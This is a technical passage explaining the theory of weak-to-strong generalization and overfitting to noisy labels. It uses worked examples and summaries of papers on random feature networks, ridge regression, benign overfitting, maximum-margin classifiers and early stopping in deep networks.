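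Suppose we choose between two supervisors. The first has a squared error of 9.1, of which the student inherits 0.1, and the second has a squared error of 1.1, of which the student inherits 1. Picking the second supervisor, which is more accurate, makes the inherited error ten times as large.

Averaging supervisors' labels can make the labels more accurate without improving the student. Suppose two graders make the errors u + v and u − v, where u and v are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the student can represent only u. Averaging their grades halves the squared error of the labels, from 2 to 1. But the student inherits u from either grader and from the average, so its error stays the same. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they did. They leave open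 how often real supervisors differ in this way.

### The same labels, a gain or a loss

The misfit theorem assumes that the student can represent the intent, and the labels are not enough to check this. Suppose the grader considers length a merit, so that the intent is q + l and every label is correct. The labels, the student and the misfit of 0.64 are the same as before. But the supervisor's error is now 0 and the student's is 0.64, so the gain of 0.64 becomes a loss of 0.64.

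This is the earlier swap of f for f + h and e for e − h. No procedure that receives only the labels can detect the swap, whatever its implicit bias. Li and Cai prove that this holds even if the procedure has unlimited inputs, trains any number of trial students, or makes random choices.

Li and Cai show that the ambiguity can arise even when the student is well suited to the task. In their example, a student trained on correct labels would beat every supervisor. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, with values +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The intent is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

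| | Intent ½u + v | Intent −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Its mean square | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Its mean square | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

In the first world the supervisor is right about v, so a student that can't use v loses accuracy. In the second world the supervisor has v backwards, so the student does better by ignoring v than by copying the supervisor's mistake. With correct labels, the student's error would be 1 in both worlds.

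A second supervisor, whose labels are −2u + z − v, has a gain of 3 in the first world and −1 in the second. The best training mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. Without correct labels, any rule for predicting whether the student will beat the first supervisor is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

Even if we know that the supervisors were trained properly on correct labels, we can't tell whether a student will improve on them. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the intent is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. One supervisor can use only u and the other only v, and each fits the intent as well as its one feature allows, so their predictions are u and v in both cases. A student whose only feature is u − v + 2z, trained on the first supervisor's labels, gains 1/6 in the first case and loses 5/2 in the second.

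A few correct labels can settle the matter. If s stands for the student's predictions, the gain is

‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩.

We know everything in the formula except ⟨f, g − s⟩, which we can estimate by multiplying each correct label by the gap between the supervisor's prediction and the student's, then averaging. In the coin-flip example the gap is v, and the formula gives 6 − 5 − 2 = −1 or 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. One noiseless correct label is enough to tell which, because the two intents have opposite signs on every input. In general, the number of correct labels needed grows with their noise and with the inverse square of the gain's distance from zero. It doesn't depend on how many features the student has, so testing whether weak supervision helped can take far fewer correct labels than training on them would.

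### Students of narrower networks

When the supervisor is a trained model, we may know enough about how it was built to work out where its errors lie. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a student whose only advantage over its supervisor is having many more units. Both models are random feature networks, which keep their random first-layer weights fixed and train only the second layer. The supervisor trains on unlimited correct labels until it is as accurate as its width allows. The student then starts from zero, trains on the supervisor's predictions and stops early.

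Each unit in the network responds to one random direction of the input, and its response has both a linear component and nonlinear ones. A wide network can combine its units so that the nonlinear components nearly cancel, but a narrow network has too few units to do this. The nonlinear components that remain cause errors in its predictions, and the pattern of these errors depends on which random units the network has.

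The ripples are a systematic error, since they depend only on the input, and a wide enough student can learn all of them. But they lie mostly along directions with small eigenvalues, so the student learns them slowly.

Oliveira and Paquette turned this picture into formulas, for a student of unlimited width. On average over the random units, a supervisor with m units behaves like ridge regression with a penalty ν that satisfies

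the sum over all directions of λ_j/(λ_j + ν) = m.

Each term is close to 1 when λ_j is much larger than ν and close to 0 when λ_j is much smaller, so about m eigenvalues lie above ν, which marks the limit of the supervisor's capacity.

Suppose that the intent has squared size 1 and lies along a direction with eigenvalue λ. On average the supervisor learns the fraction λ/(λ + ν) of it and misses ε = ν/(λ + ν). Its squared error turns out to be ε as well, and we can split it into

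ε = ε² + ε(1 − ε).

The first part is the squared bias, which comes from the shortfall shared by all supervisors of this width. The second is the variance, which comes from the ripples. If ε = 0.01, the squared bias contributes 0.0001 and the variance contributes 0.0099, or 99% of the error.

By time t, the student has learned the fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of what the supervisor's labels contain along the intended direction. On average it lacks the fraction ε + (1 − ε)exp(−λt) of the intent, so its squared error is

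(ε + (1 − ε)exp(−λt))² + ε(1 − ε)R(t).

Here R(t) is the share of the ripples' squared size that the student has copied. It is a weighted average of (1 − exp(−λ_j t))² over all directions, with weights proportional to λ_j/(λ_j + ν)². These weights are largest where λ_j equals ν, at the edge of the supervisor's capacity. The student therefore takes about 1/ν to copy the ripples there, but only about 1/λ to learn the intent. With ε = 0.01, λ is 99 times as large as ν.

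At t = 0 the formula gives an error of 1, because the student has learned nothing. As training continues, the first term falls and the second rises. With unlimited training, the sum becomes ε² + ε(1 − ε) = ε, so the student has copied the supervisor exactly and is no more accurate than it.

A good time to stop is t = (log m + log(1/ε))/λ. By then exp(−λt) has fallen to ε/m, so what the student has yet to learn is negligible compared with the supervisor's shortfall. If the student has copied hardly any of the ripples, its error is about ε². A supervisor with an error of 1% can then produce a student with an error of about 0.01%.

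According to the formulas, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's error, whatever the stopping time or the intent, when both errors are measured as fractions of the intent's squared size. The labels lack part of the intent, so a student that starts from zero cannot learn that part. Medvedev and colleagues proved a corresponding limit for the networks themselves.

For ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Oliveira and Paquette show that the student can reach this limit, up to a constant factor. If the intent is quadratic and the supervisor has d³ units, the supervisor's error shrinks as 1/d and the student's as 1/d². Their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions follow the formulas closely. For the ReLU results, they assume without proof that the random features behave like Gaussian ones with the same covariance.

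### When the parts of a task need different stopping times

A real task usually has components along eigenvectors with several different eigenvalues. If the supervisor is wide enough to learn all of these components, a range of stopping times still works well. The student must train long enough to learn the most complicated component of the intent, but stop before it learns the directions at the edge of the supervisor's capacity. Anywhere in this range, the ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's shrinks as a power of d.

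This fails if the supervisor is too narrow to learn some part of the task, even a small one. Oliveira and Paquette consider an intent that is almost entirely quadratic, with a degree-four component that makes up order 1/d of its squared size. A supervisor with d³ units learns the quadratic component and almost none of the degree-four component. The supervisor's total error is only of order 1/d, so it looks accurate, but the best student's error is also of order 1/d. The student can remove the ripples, but this lowers the error by at most a constant factor, because the student can't supply the component the supervisor never learned.

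A wider supervisor can create a conflict over when the student should stop training. With d⁵ units, the supervisor learns both components, and either one alone would allow the student to square the supervisor's error. But if the degree-four component now has a share of order d^(−5), the student can't learn it without also copying the supervisor's ripples along the other degree-four directions. Stopping earlier leaves the component out. The student's lowest achievable error is of order d^(−5), while the supervisor's is of order d^(−3). For d = 10, ignoring constants, the supervisor's error is 0.001 and the student's is at best 0.00001, whereas squaring the supervisor's error would have given 0.000001.

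A stopping time that works well on most of a task may work poorly on a small part of it. If a grader's rubric has one subtle criterion that affects few grades, missing it will barely raise the student's average error.

### Supervisors that fitted noise

The narrow supervisor had perfect data but too few units. The supervisor in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) has all the features it needs but has fitted some of the random errors in its training labels. Supervisor and student both use ridge regression, and the student trains on fresh inputs that the supervisor has labeled. The inputs vary equally in all d directions, so the student cannot separate the signal from the noise by learning some directions faster than others.

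Even so, more shrinkage can help. Suppose the supervisor's weights are the true weights, with squared size 1, plus unrelated noise with squared size 0.5. If the student multiplies the supervisor's weights by 2/3, the squared error falls from 0.5 to (1/3)² + (2/3)² × 0.5 = 0.33. Losing a third of the signal adds 0.11 to the error, but shrinking the noise removes 0.28. With plenty of data, a ridge penalty on the student has this effect.

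A ridge student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor hasn't shrunk its weights enough. For n training labels with noise of variance σ², inputs with d dimensions, and true weights of squared size 1, the best penalty for the supervisor is σ²d/n. Moniri and Hassani prove that no ridge student can beat a supervisor whose penalty is at least this large. In one of their simulations, with 500 dimensions, 2,000 labels and σ² = 1, the best penalty is 0.25.

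If the supervisor's penalty is smaller, the result depends on how much data the student has. A student with more examples than weights outperforms the supervisor with any sufficiently small penalty. A student with fewer examples than weights already loses information, so its penalty must fall within a certain range, and for some settings no penalty works. The student improves on a poorly tuned supervisor by removing some of the noise the supervisor fitted, so it can't improve on a well-tuned supervisor this way.

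In the second setting, the student's earlier training has given it a direction that the penalty barely shrinks. The student's error falls in proportion to the square of the correlation between this direction and the true weights. When the two are close, the student can shrink the noise in all other directions while losing little of the intent. In simulations with an optimally tuned supervisor, a student whose direction was unrelated to the task never beat the supervisor, but one with a correlation of 0.98 did for some penalties. This advantage comes from the student's earlier training rather than the supervisor's labels, and the penalty would also barely shrink a direction that matched one of the supervisor's mistakes.

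Moniri and Hassani also analyze a nonlinear student that starts out knowing a skill its supervisor can't learn. In their example, conversing in a new language takes general reasoning as well as vocabulary and grammar, but the supervisor learns only the vocabulary and grammar. They prove that a single gradient step on the supervisor's labels can teach the student the language-specific part without erasing its reasoning, while too much training may erase it. The theorem describes which directions appear in the student's first layer, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the student's final predictions are more accurate.

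Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, study SGD that uses each example once and halves its learning rate at regular intervals. The supervisor's weights then contain noise from its labels and from the random examples that set the direction of each step. In N steps with starting learning rate η, SGD mainly learns the directions whose eigenvalues exceed

2 ln N × log₂ N / (ηN),

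and hardly changes the weights in the others. For η = 0.1, this cutoff is about 0.245 with 10,000 examples and 0.0055 with a million.

A student trained in the same way filters out much of the supervisor's noise below its own cutoff. Wu, Zhang and colleagues divide the student's error into a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on by the supervisor, and error from the student's own training. The filtering reduces the second part. Above the cutoff, the student learns nearly everything in the labels, including any mistakes there. At best, it learns what an ideally trained supervisor with the same features would have taught it. Giving the student more examples lowers the cutoff, so it learns finer parts of the intent but also more of the supervisor's noise.

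### Too few labels to copy everything

So far, each student had better features, a stronger penalty, or training that ended early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show that a student can outperform its supervisor without any of these. In their first setting, supervisor and student have the same features, and both train without a penalty until they fit their labels exactly. The student can still do better if it has the right number of examples.

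An example with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose the inputs are an essay's argument quality and length, each measured relative to an average essay. The true weights are (1, 2) and noise adds (2, −1), so the supervisor's weights are (3, 1). If the supervisor labels a single essay with inputs (1, 2), the label is 3 + 2 = 5. As in the first worked example of gradient descent, the student finds the minimum-norm fit, which here is (1, 2), the true weights without the noise. If the supervisor also labels a second essay whose inputs aren't a multiple of the first's, only (3, 1) fits both labels, so the student copies the supervisor exactly. If the only labeled essay instead has inputs (2, −1), the label is again 5, but the student learns only the noise, (2, −1).

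In general, the student keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the span of its training inputs. Random inputs point mostly in high-variance directions, so a student with few examples mainly keeps the part along those directions. Limiting the number of examples therefore acts much like stopping training early. The student misses too much of the intent if it has too few examples, and learns the supervisor's noise if it has too many.

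Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the favorable range for the number of examples when the eigenvalues fall off as a power law. The range can be one interval, two separate intervals, or every number of examples below the number of weights, depending on the noise and the rate of decay. The filter removes only mistakes in directions that the inputs rarely cover, so the student learns a mistake in a high-variance direction as easily as it would learn the intended signal there.

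In the second setting, the student has more random features than its supervisor, and the filtering comes from whichever is scarcer, examples or student features. When examples are scarcer, the student outperforms the supervisor only if the number of examples falls within a bounded interval. When features are scarcer, the student needs a minimum number of them to outperform the supervisor, and more examples then help by reducing its estimation error. Collecting more labels from a weak supervisor can therefore help or hurt the same kind of student.

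Some evidence from language models supports this. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more examples labeled by the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage. This fits their upper limit, though other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Stronger features can also make exact fitting useful, as in *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting*, where the supervisor's labels are close to random guesses.

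### Supervisors that learned the wrong thing

In these theories of narrow, noisy and undertrained supervisors, the supervisor learned from correct labels, or from labels whose random errors average to zero. Its training target was the intended behavior, but it fell short because it had too few units, too little data or too weak a penalty. A student can remove these errors. A supervisor trained by people who share a bias differs because its training target was the intended behavior plus the bias.

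We can add such a bias to the random feature example, keeping ε = 0.01. Suppose the people who labeled the supervisor's training data had a preference for length that was unrelated to the intent but had the same eigenvalue as the intent, and that its squared size was 0.04. The formulas then give the supervisor a squared error of about 0.050 relative to the real intent. A student that stops at the right time and copies none of the ripples has an error of about 0.039. It removes nearly all of the error due to the supervisor's narrow width but keeps almost all of the preference, so the error falls by only about a fifth. Without the preference, the error would have fallen by a factor of a hundred.

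## Training until every wrong label is fitted

Early stopping, weight penalties and scarce labels each keep a student model from fitting some of its supervisor's labels. Without these limits, a large student trains until it reproduces every label, so its predictions on the training inputs contain all of the supervisor's errors. On new inputs, the harm from these errors can still range from almost none to total failure.

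### Storing a wrong label without using it

Suppose a student stores its training examples in a table. If an input is in the table, the student returns the recorded label. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the labels of the training examples that share one informative feature with the input. This student fits every wrong label, but a single wrong label hardly ever changes a vote.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares this student with four standard methods on an artificial task. The correct label depends on a feature with eight values, and each input also has 16 irrelevant binary features. Random flips corrupt 20% of the labels at four of the eight values and 10% at the other four. With 4,096 training examples, all five students fit 99.9% of the training labels. On new inputs, the table-and-vote student's error rate is 0.1 percentage points above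 the lowest achievable. The gap is 0.5 points for a random forest, 6.4 for gradient boosting, 12.5 for a student that copies the label of the nearest training example, and 13.1 for a full-depth decision tree.

Nikolaou proves that every student that fits all its labels stores the same amount of information about the random errors, 0.595 bits per example in this task. The students differ in how much of that information affects their predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou measures this by how much the prediction at a given input would vary if the training set were redrawn many times. If it would never vary, the particular mistakes in any one training set have no influence on that prediction.

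### Where the minimum-norm solution puts the errors

The table-and-vote student is designed to separate exceptions from the general rule, but a linear student trained by gradient descent can do something similar without being designed to.

With squared loss and weights that start at zero, gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution. If the rows of X are the training inputs and there are more weights than examples, this solution is

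w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹g = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹f + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e.

The student's weights are therefore the minimum-norm fit to the intended labels plus the minimum-norm fit to the errors. The second part reproduces every error on the training inputs. Its effect on the prediction for a new input depends on which directions it lies in.

Suppose we train a grader on 100 essays. Each essay has a quality score with standard deviation 100 and 10,000 word counts, each with standard deviation 1, all measured relative to the average essay. The intended grade depends only on quality and has variance 1, and each recorded grade also contains a random error with variance 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the word counts of different training essays are exactly orthogonal, as the nuisance features are in Ranade and Sahai's model.

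The squares of one essay's word counts sum to about 10,000. To raise that essay's predicted grade by 1, the student can add the essay's word counts, divided by 10,000, to its weights. This leaves its predictions for the other training essays unchanged. A new essay has unrelated word counts, so its predicted grade moves by about 0.01. A hundred such corrections with random signs shift that grade by about 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. The random errors also distort the student's estimate of how much quality matters, as they would in ordinary regression, and this adds another 0.01. The student reproduces every wrong grade, yet its squared error on new essays is about 0.02, one-fiftieth of the supervisor's.

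Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. After setting aside the k largest, there are two ways to count how many directions effectively remain:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

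If the remaining variances are all equal, both formulas give the number of remaining directions. If a few of them dominate, both give a small number. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant. As long as k* is well below n, random errors with variance σ² add

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the student's expected squared error, up to constant factors. The student estimates the k* leading directions as in ordinary regression, at a cost of σ²/n each. It uses the others to store the errors, and this is cheap if there are effectively many more of them than examples.

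In the grading example, the variances are 10,000 for quality and 1 for each word count, so r₀ = 20,000/10,000 = 2, while r₁ and R₁ are both 10,000. Then k* = 1, and the formula gives 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02, as before. The student must also learn the intended dependence on quality, which a small r₀/n ensures. Here r₀/n is 0.02, and the student learns 99% of that dependence.

If each variance were instead half the one before it, r_k would be 2 for every k and would never reach bn. Bartlett and colleagues show that the random errors then add at least a constant fraction of σ² to the student's error, however many examples there are. For an infinite list of variances that stays the same as n grows, only a narrow range of decay rates is favorable. Variances proportional to 1/(k ln²(k+1)) decay slowly enough, but those proportional to 1/k² decay too fast. The range is much wider when the number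 of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to students that minimize measures of size other than the usual norm.

Fitting every label also has a cost that has nothing to do with mistakes. In the grading example, call the total variance of the word counts D. The student learns the fraction

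λ/(λ + D/n)

of any component of the labels that lies along a direction with variance λ. The word counts act as a built-in penalty of strength D/n, like the private directions in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernels. The student explains the rest of that component with word counts, which don't carry over to new essays.

With λ = 100, D = 50,000 and 500 correct labels, the fraction is one half and the squared error is about 0.25. Ranade and Sahai calculate that the best combination of the training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples. This combination must overshoot the training labels, because giving the shared signal its proper weight also magnifies the private features. A single pass of SGD with a large learning rate comes close to this solution, and its training error can exceed that of a student that always predicts zero.

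### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The grading example works because it has a hundred word counts for every essay. If we kept adding essays without adding word counts, there would eventually be too few word counts to store the mistakes. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies training procedures by what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error on new inputs approaches the lowest achievable level, and tempered if it settles at a higher but finite level. It is catastrophic if the error grows without bound or, in classification, if predictions become no better than guessing.

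A student that draws straight lines between neighboring training points is a simple example of tempered overfitting. If the random error in each label has variance σ², half of that variance remains midway between two points, where the student averages their labels. More remains closer to either point, and the average over the interval is two-thirds of σ². More examples bring the points closer together, but each prediction still depends on only two labels, so the errors don't average out.

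Mallinar and colleagues calculated the limit for kernel models that fit every label, using the kernel's eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α), the random errors add (α − 1)σ² to the squared error. The Laplace kernel, which falls exponentially with the distance between inputs, has α = (d + 1)/d in d dimensions, so the added error is σ²/d. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power, and its overfitting is catastrophic. A fixed ridge penalty makes the fit benign in both cases, but the student then no longer fits every label.

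The calculation treats the eigenfunctions as if they were independent Gaussian random variables, which *Mind the spikes* (2023) points out is a heuristic. We can check it in one dimension, because the Laplace kernel there approaches straight-line interpolation. The formula identifies the right kind of overfitting in this case, but it gives an added error of σ², while the true value is 2σ²/3.

Proofs that don't rely on this approximation also rule out benign overfitting for most common kernels in a fixed number of dimensions. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, prove this for a broad class of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs. *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* (2023) reaches the same conclusion under other mild assumptions.

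*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) explains geometrically why the error from fitting wrong labels persists as the training set grows, for functions with limited derivatives. If n training points fill a region in d dimensions, the gaps between neighbors are about n^(−1/d) wide. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label can't return to the correct value immediately, so it stays wrong over a neighborhood whose width is a fixed fraction of the gap and whose volume is therefore proportional to 1/n. With a constant share of wrong labels, the number of these neighborhoods grows in proportion to n, so their total volume doesn't shrink. The proof covers a certain range of smoothness and applies to any solution whose norm is within a constant factor of the minimum.

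A student can fit wrong labels harmlessly in a few dimensions only if its exceptions are much narrower than the gaps between training examples. Ordinary kernels penalize such spikes heavily. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) recounts that adding a spike component to the kernel can make exact fitting benign, sometimes with the best possible rate of improvement. The preference for smooth functions therefore helps a student ignore random errors early in training but becomes a drawback once the student has to fit them. Mallinar and colleagues find that deep networks are usually tempered too when trained to fit every label, and close to benign when training stops early.

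### The maximum-margin limit

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, and their weights never settle. Let each label y be +1 or −1, and let the student's score for an input be w · x. The logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + exp(−y w · x)), which approaches but never reaches zero as the score grows in the direction of the label. If some weights give every training example a score with the same sign as its label, the data are linearly separable, and scaling those weights up always lowers the loss. With at least as many independent weights as examples, such weights exist for any labels, including wrong ones.

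Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights then grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution. This is the direction of the smallest weights for which

y_i w · x_i ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The margin of example i is y_i w · x_i. Late in training, an example pulls on the weights with a strength of about exp(−margin), so one with margin 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with margin 20. Only the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, still affect the direction of the weights. Mislabeled examples are often among them, because a student that has learned the general pattern initially predicts the opposite of their labels.

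The limit is the same for any starting weights, unlike with squared loss, but the student approaches it very slowly. After t steps, the training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the distance to the final direction usually shrinks as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only halves the distance, so a student may stop far from the limit.

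In high enough dimensions, every training example can become a support vector. All the margins then equal 1, so w · x_i = y_i, and the maximum-margin solution is also the minimum-norm fit to the labels. Lai and colleagues list this agreement among the known results for linear models in high dimensions. When it holds, models trained with logistic loss and squared loss fit wrong labels in the same way.

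### What stopping early adds in logistic regression

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* compares students trained to the limit with students stopped earlier. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w* · x)) for some true weights w*. Because the labels are random, even a student with weights w* can disagree with some of them, but when there are more dimensions than examples, a student can fit them all.

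For every problem of this kind, a student whose training stops at the right time approaches the lowest achievable logistic loss on new inputs as the number of examples grows, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If training continues forever, the loss on new inputs grows without bound, because the growing weights push every predicted probability towards 0 or 1. For example, if 80% of essays of a certain kind deserve a pass, a student that predicts "pass" with near certainty may be making the best single guess, but its loss on the other 20% keeps growing as it becomes more certain.

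Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so a student with terrible probabilities might still classify well. The paper therefore gives a separate result for classification error. It considers problems where the signal lies in a few directions and the total number of directions is about n ln n, only slightly more than the number of examples, n. Any classifier that fits every training label then has an error rate above the lowest achievable, by at least order 1/√(ln n). Ignoring constants, halving this excess requires increasing the number of examples from a thousand to a trillion (1,000⁴). If the student stops early, the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy.

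The lower bound holds for *every* classifier that fits the training labels, so in these problems no implicit bias toward a particular perfect fit can make up for fitting the noise. This doesn't contradict the examples of benign overfitting, because those have many more spare directions.

In the theorems, the favorable time to stop is when the training loss has fallen to about that of the true weights, or of a simplified version of them. Nobody knows that loss in practice, so the results describe what a perfectly chosen stopping time could achieve. Also, if the supervisor passes long essays too readily, a well-calibrated student predicts how likely the supervisor is to pass an essay, not how likely the essay is to deserve a pass.

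### When the errors depend on the input

For squared loss, Bartlett and colleagues likewise count any linear systematic error as part of the target. The filter λ/(λ + D/n) shows how much of such an error the grader would learn. Suppose the supervisor also rewards an irrelevant feature, and consider three possible variances for it. The word counts again have total variance D = 10,000.

| Variance of the feature behind the mistake | Fraction learned from 100 essays | Fraction learned from 1,000 essays |
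|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.091 |

If the mistake depends on a feature that varies as much as quality does, the student learns the mistake as thoroughly as the intent. If it depends on one of the word counts, the student mostly fits it as it would fit random errors, memorizing an exception for each training essay and hardly repeating the mistake on new ones. The student would also hardly apply an intent to new essays if that intent depended on the same word count.

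More labels increase the fraction learned in every row. Here they also increase the harm from random errors, from 0.02σ² to about 0.10σ², because 1,000 essays share the same 10,000 word counts. Adding word counts would make the random errors harmless again and slow the learning of systematic errors, but it would also weaken the intent.

In classification, some errors that depend on the input are harmless. In Nikolaou's task, label flips are twice as common at some feature values as at others, but most labels are right at every value, so the majority vote is right too. The vote fails only where the supervisor is wrong more often than right. If graders pass most long, weak essays, a student that votes among those essays will pass them too. Nikolaou's measure of influence can't detect this error, because every new training set from the same graders leads to the same wrong prediction. He proposes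 using the measure to choose among students without held-out labels. On 15 real data sets with added label noise, the performance gap between the chosen student and the best available one was 60% smaller with this method than with held-out labels. But he reports that the method fails when errors are more common in one class than in another.

In *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, Chatterji and Long (2020) show that the maximum-margin classifier is still nearly optimal when an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt, as long as the adversary can change only a limited fraction of them and the number of dimensions is large enough. A likely reason is that when two classes lie on opposite sides of zero along the intended direction, each wrong label roughly cancels the pull of one correct label. Flipping 10% of the labels then weakens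 the intended direction by about 20% but doesn't reverse it. That reduction would count as an error under squared error, but classification depends only on the sign.

### Nearly random labels and an accurate student

*Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves the most extreme result of this kind. As the amount of data grows, the supervisor's accuracy falls to 50%, while the student fits all of the supervisor's labels and its accuracy rises to 100%. The supervisor's errors are functions of the input, and the student has every feature it would need to copy them.

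The supervisor and the student are both linear classifiers, each the minimum-norm fit to its training labels of +1 and −1. The supervisor trains on n correct labels. It then labels a larger set of m new inputs, and the student trains on those inputs with the supervisor's labels. The features are Gaussian, with a few favored ones that have high variance and many unfavored ones that have low variance. A single favored feature determines the correct label. The supervisor has a subset of the student's features, and its favored features stand out less from the rest.

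The theorem states its conditions as powers of n. For example, they allow a supervisor with n^1.5 features and a student with n² features that trains on n^1.1 labels. At n = 1,000, the supervisor has about 32,000 features, and the student has a million features and about 2,000 labels. Each model could have four favored features. A favored feature can then have about 250 times the variance of an unfavored one in the student, but only about 1.4 times in the supervisor. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't give the accuracies at n = 1,000.

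The supervisor has learned a little about the feature that matters, but its predictions come mostly from tiny weights on thousands of unfavored features, so its labels agree with the truth only slightly more than half the time. If they agree 52% of the time, about 5,200 of 10,000 labels will match the sign of the feature that matters. An unrelated feature would match about 5,000, give or take 50, so the labels together clearly identify the feature that matters, even though each label looks random on its own.

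The student amplifies this small agreement because the right feature has a high variance. The mistakes are spread over so many unfavored features that no single one receives much weight. Wu and Sahai write the student's score as a multiple ρ of the correct feature plus independent noise of size 1. The accuracy is then

1/2 + arctan(ρ)/π,

which is 53% for ρ = 0.1, 75% for ρ = 1 and 97% for ρ = 10. Successful training makes ρ grow without limit, even though the corresponding ratio for the supervisor shrinks to zero.

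If the number of labels is below a certain power of n, the number of correct labels the supervisor trained on, the student guesses at random, as the supervisor does. In some settings the student would also fail if it trained on those n correct labels, so many nearly random labels can be more useful than a few correct ones. But if both models have the same features, no number of labels satisfies the conditions, and a student can't do better than chance by training on its own guesses. The gain comes from the student's better features, which Wu and Sahai think of as the product of earlier training.

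The theorem makes strong assumptions, including that the correct label depends on exactly one of the student's principal directions and that the supervisor's mistakes lie mainly in directions that have low variance for the student. Wu and Sahai argue that the sharp jump from guessing to perfect accuracy essentially requires the first assumption. In simulations with n = 50, the supervisor was close to guessing and the student's accuracy rose gradually as it received more labels.

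Wu and Sahai expect a different outcome, though they haven't proved it, if the supervisor's mistakes lie mostly along one direction that has intermediate variance for the student. With enough labels, the student would learn that direction and imitate the supervisor. In the grading example, the feature with variance 100 is such a direction.

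## Why neural networks fit correct labels first

Most of the students analyzed so far have fixed features, so we could calculate in advance which directions they would learn first. A deep network builds its own features during training, so no fixed filter describes it exactly, but it still tends to learn in a similar order. If some of its training labels are wrong at random, it usually learns the general pattern first and memorizes the wrong labels later.

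### Two phases of training

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, documented this order in image classifiers. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones in CIFAR10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels and fell as they fitted the rest. To measure how complicated the learned function was, Arpit and colleagues also counted how many images a tiny change could push into another class. That number rose sharply when the networks began to fit the random labels.

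In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) examined a network's predictions on the mislabeled training images themselves, which held-out accuracy doesn't measure. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier. At first the network assigned many of the mislabeled images to their true classes, but later it reproduced the wrong labels.

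*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) gives figures for simple fully connected networks after five epochs, or passes through the training set:

| Corrupted labels | Mislabeled examples given their true label | Training labels fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 79.0% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 59.1% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 39.3% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 20.0% |

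The last column is close to the share of correct labels in each row, and at this point the networks had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs the networks reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. Stopping at epoch 5 would have produced a network far more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

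### How the correct labels lose their lead

The gradient of the loss explains both phases. In a linear two-class classifier trained with logistic loss, each example pushes the weights along its input in proportion to its residual, which is the gap between its label and the predicted probability.

Liu and colleagues analyze inputs from two groups, one centered at a vector v of length 1 and the other at −v. Every input contains Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of p dimensions. Each input's correct label is its group. With probability Δ, a coin flip replaces the label, so a fraction Δ/2 of the labels is wrong.

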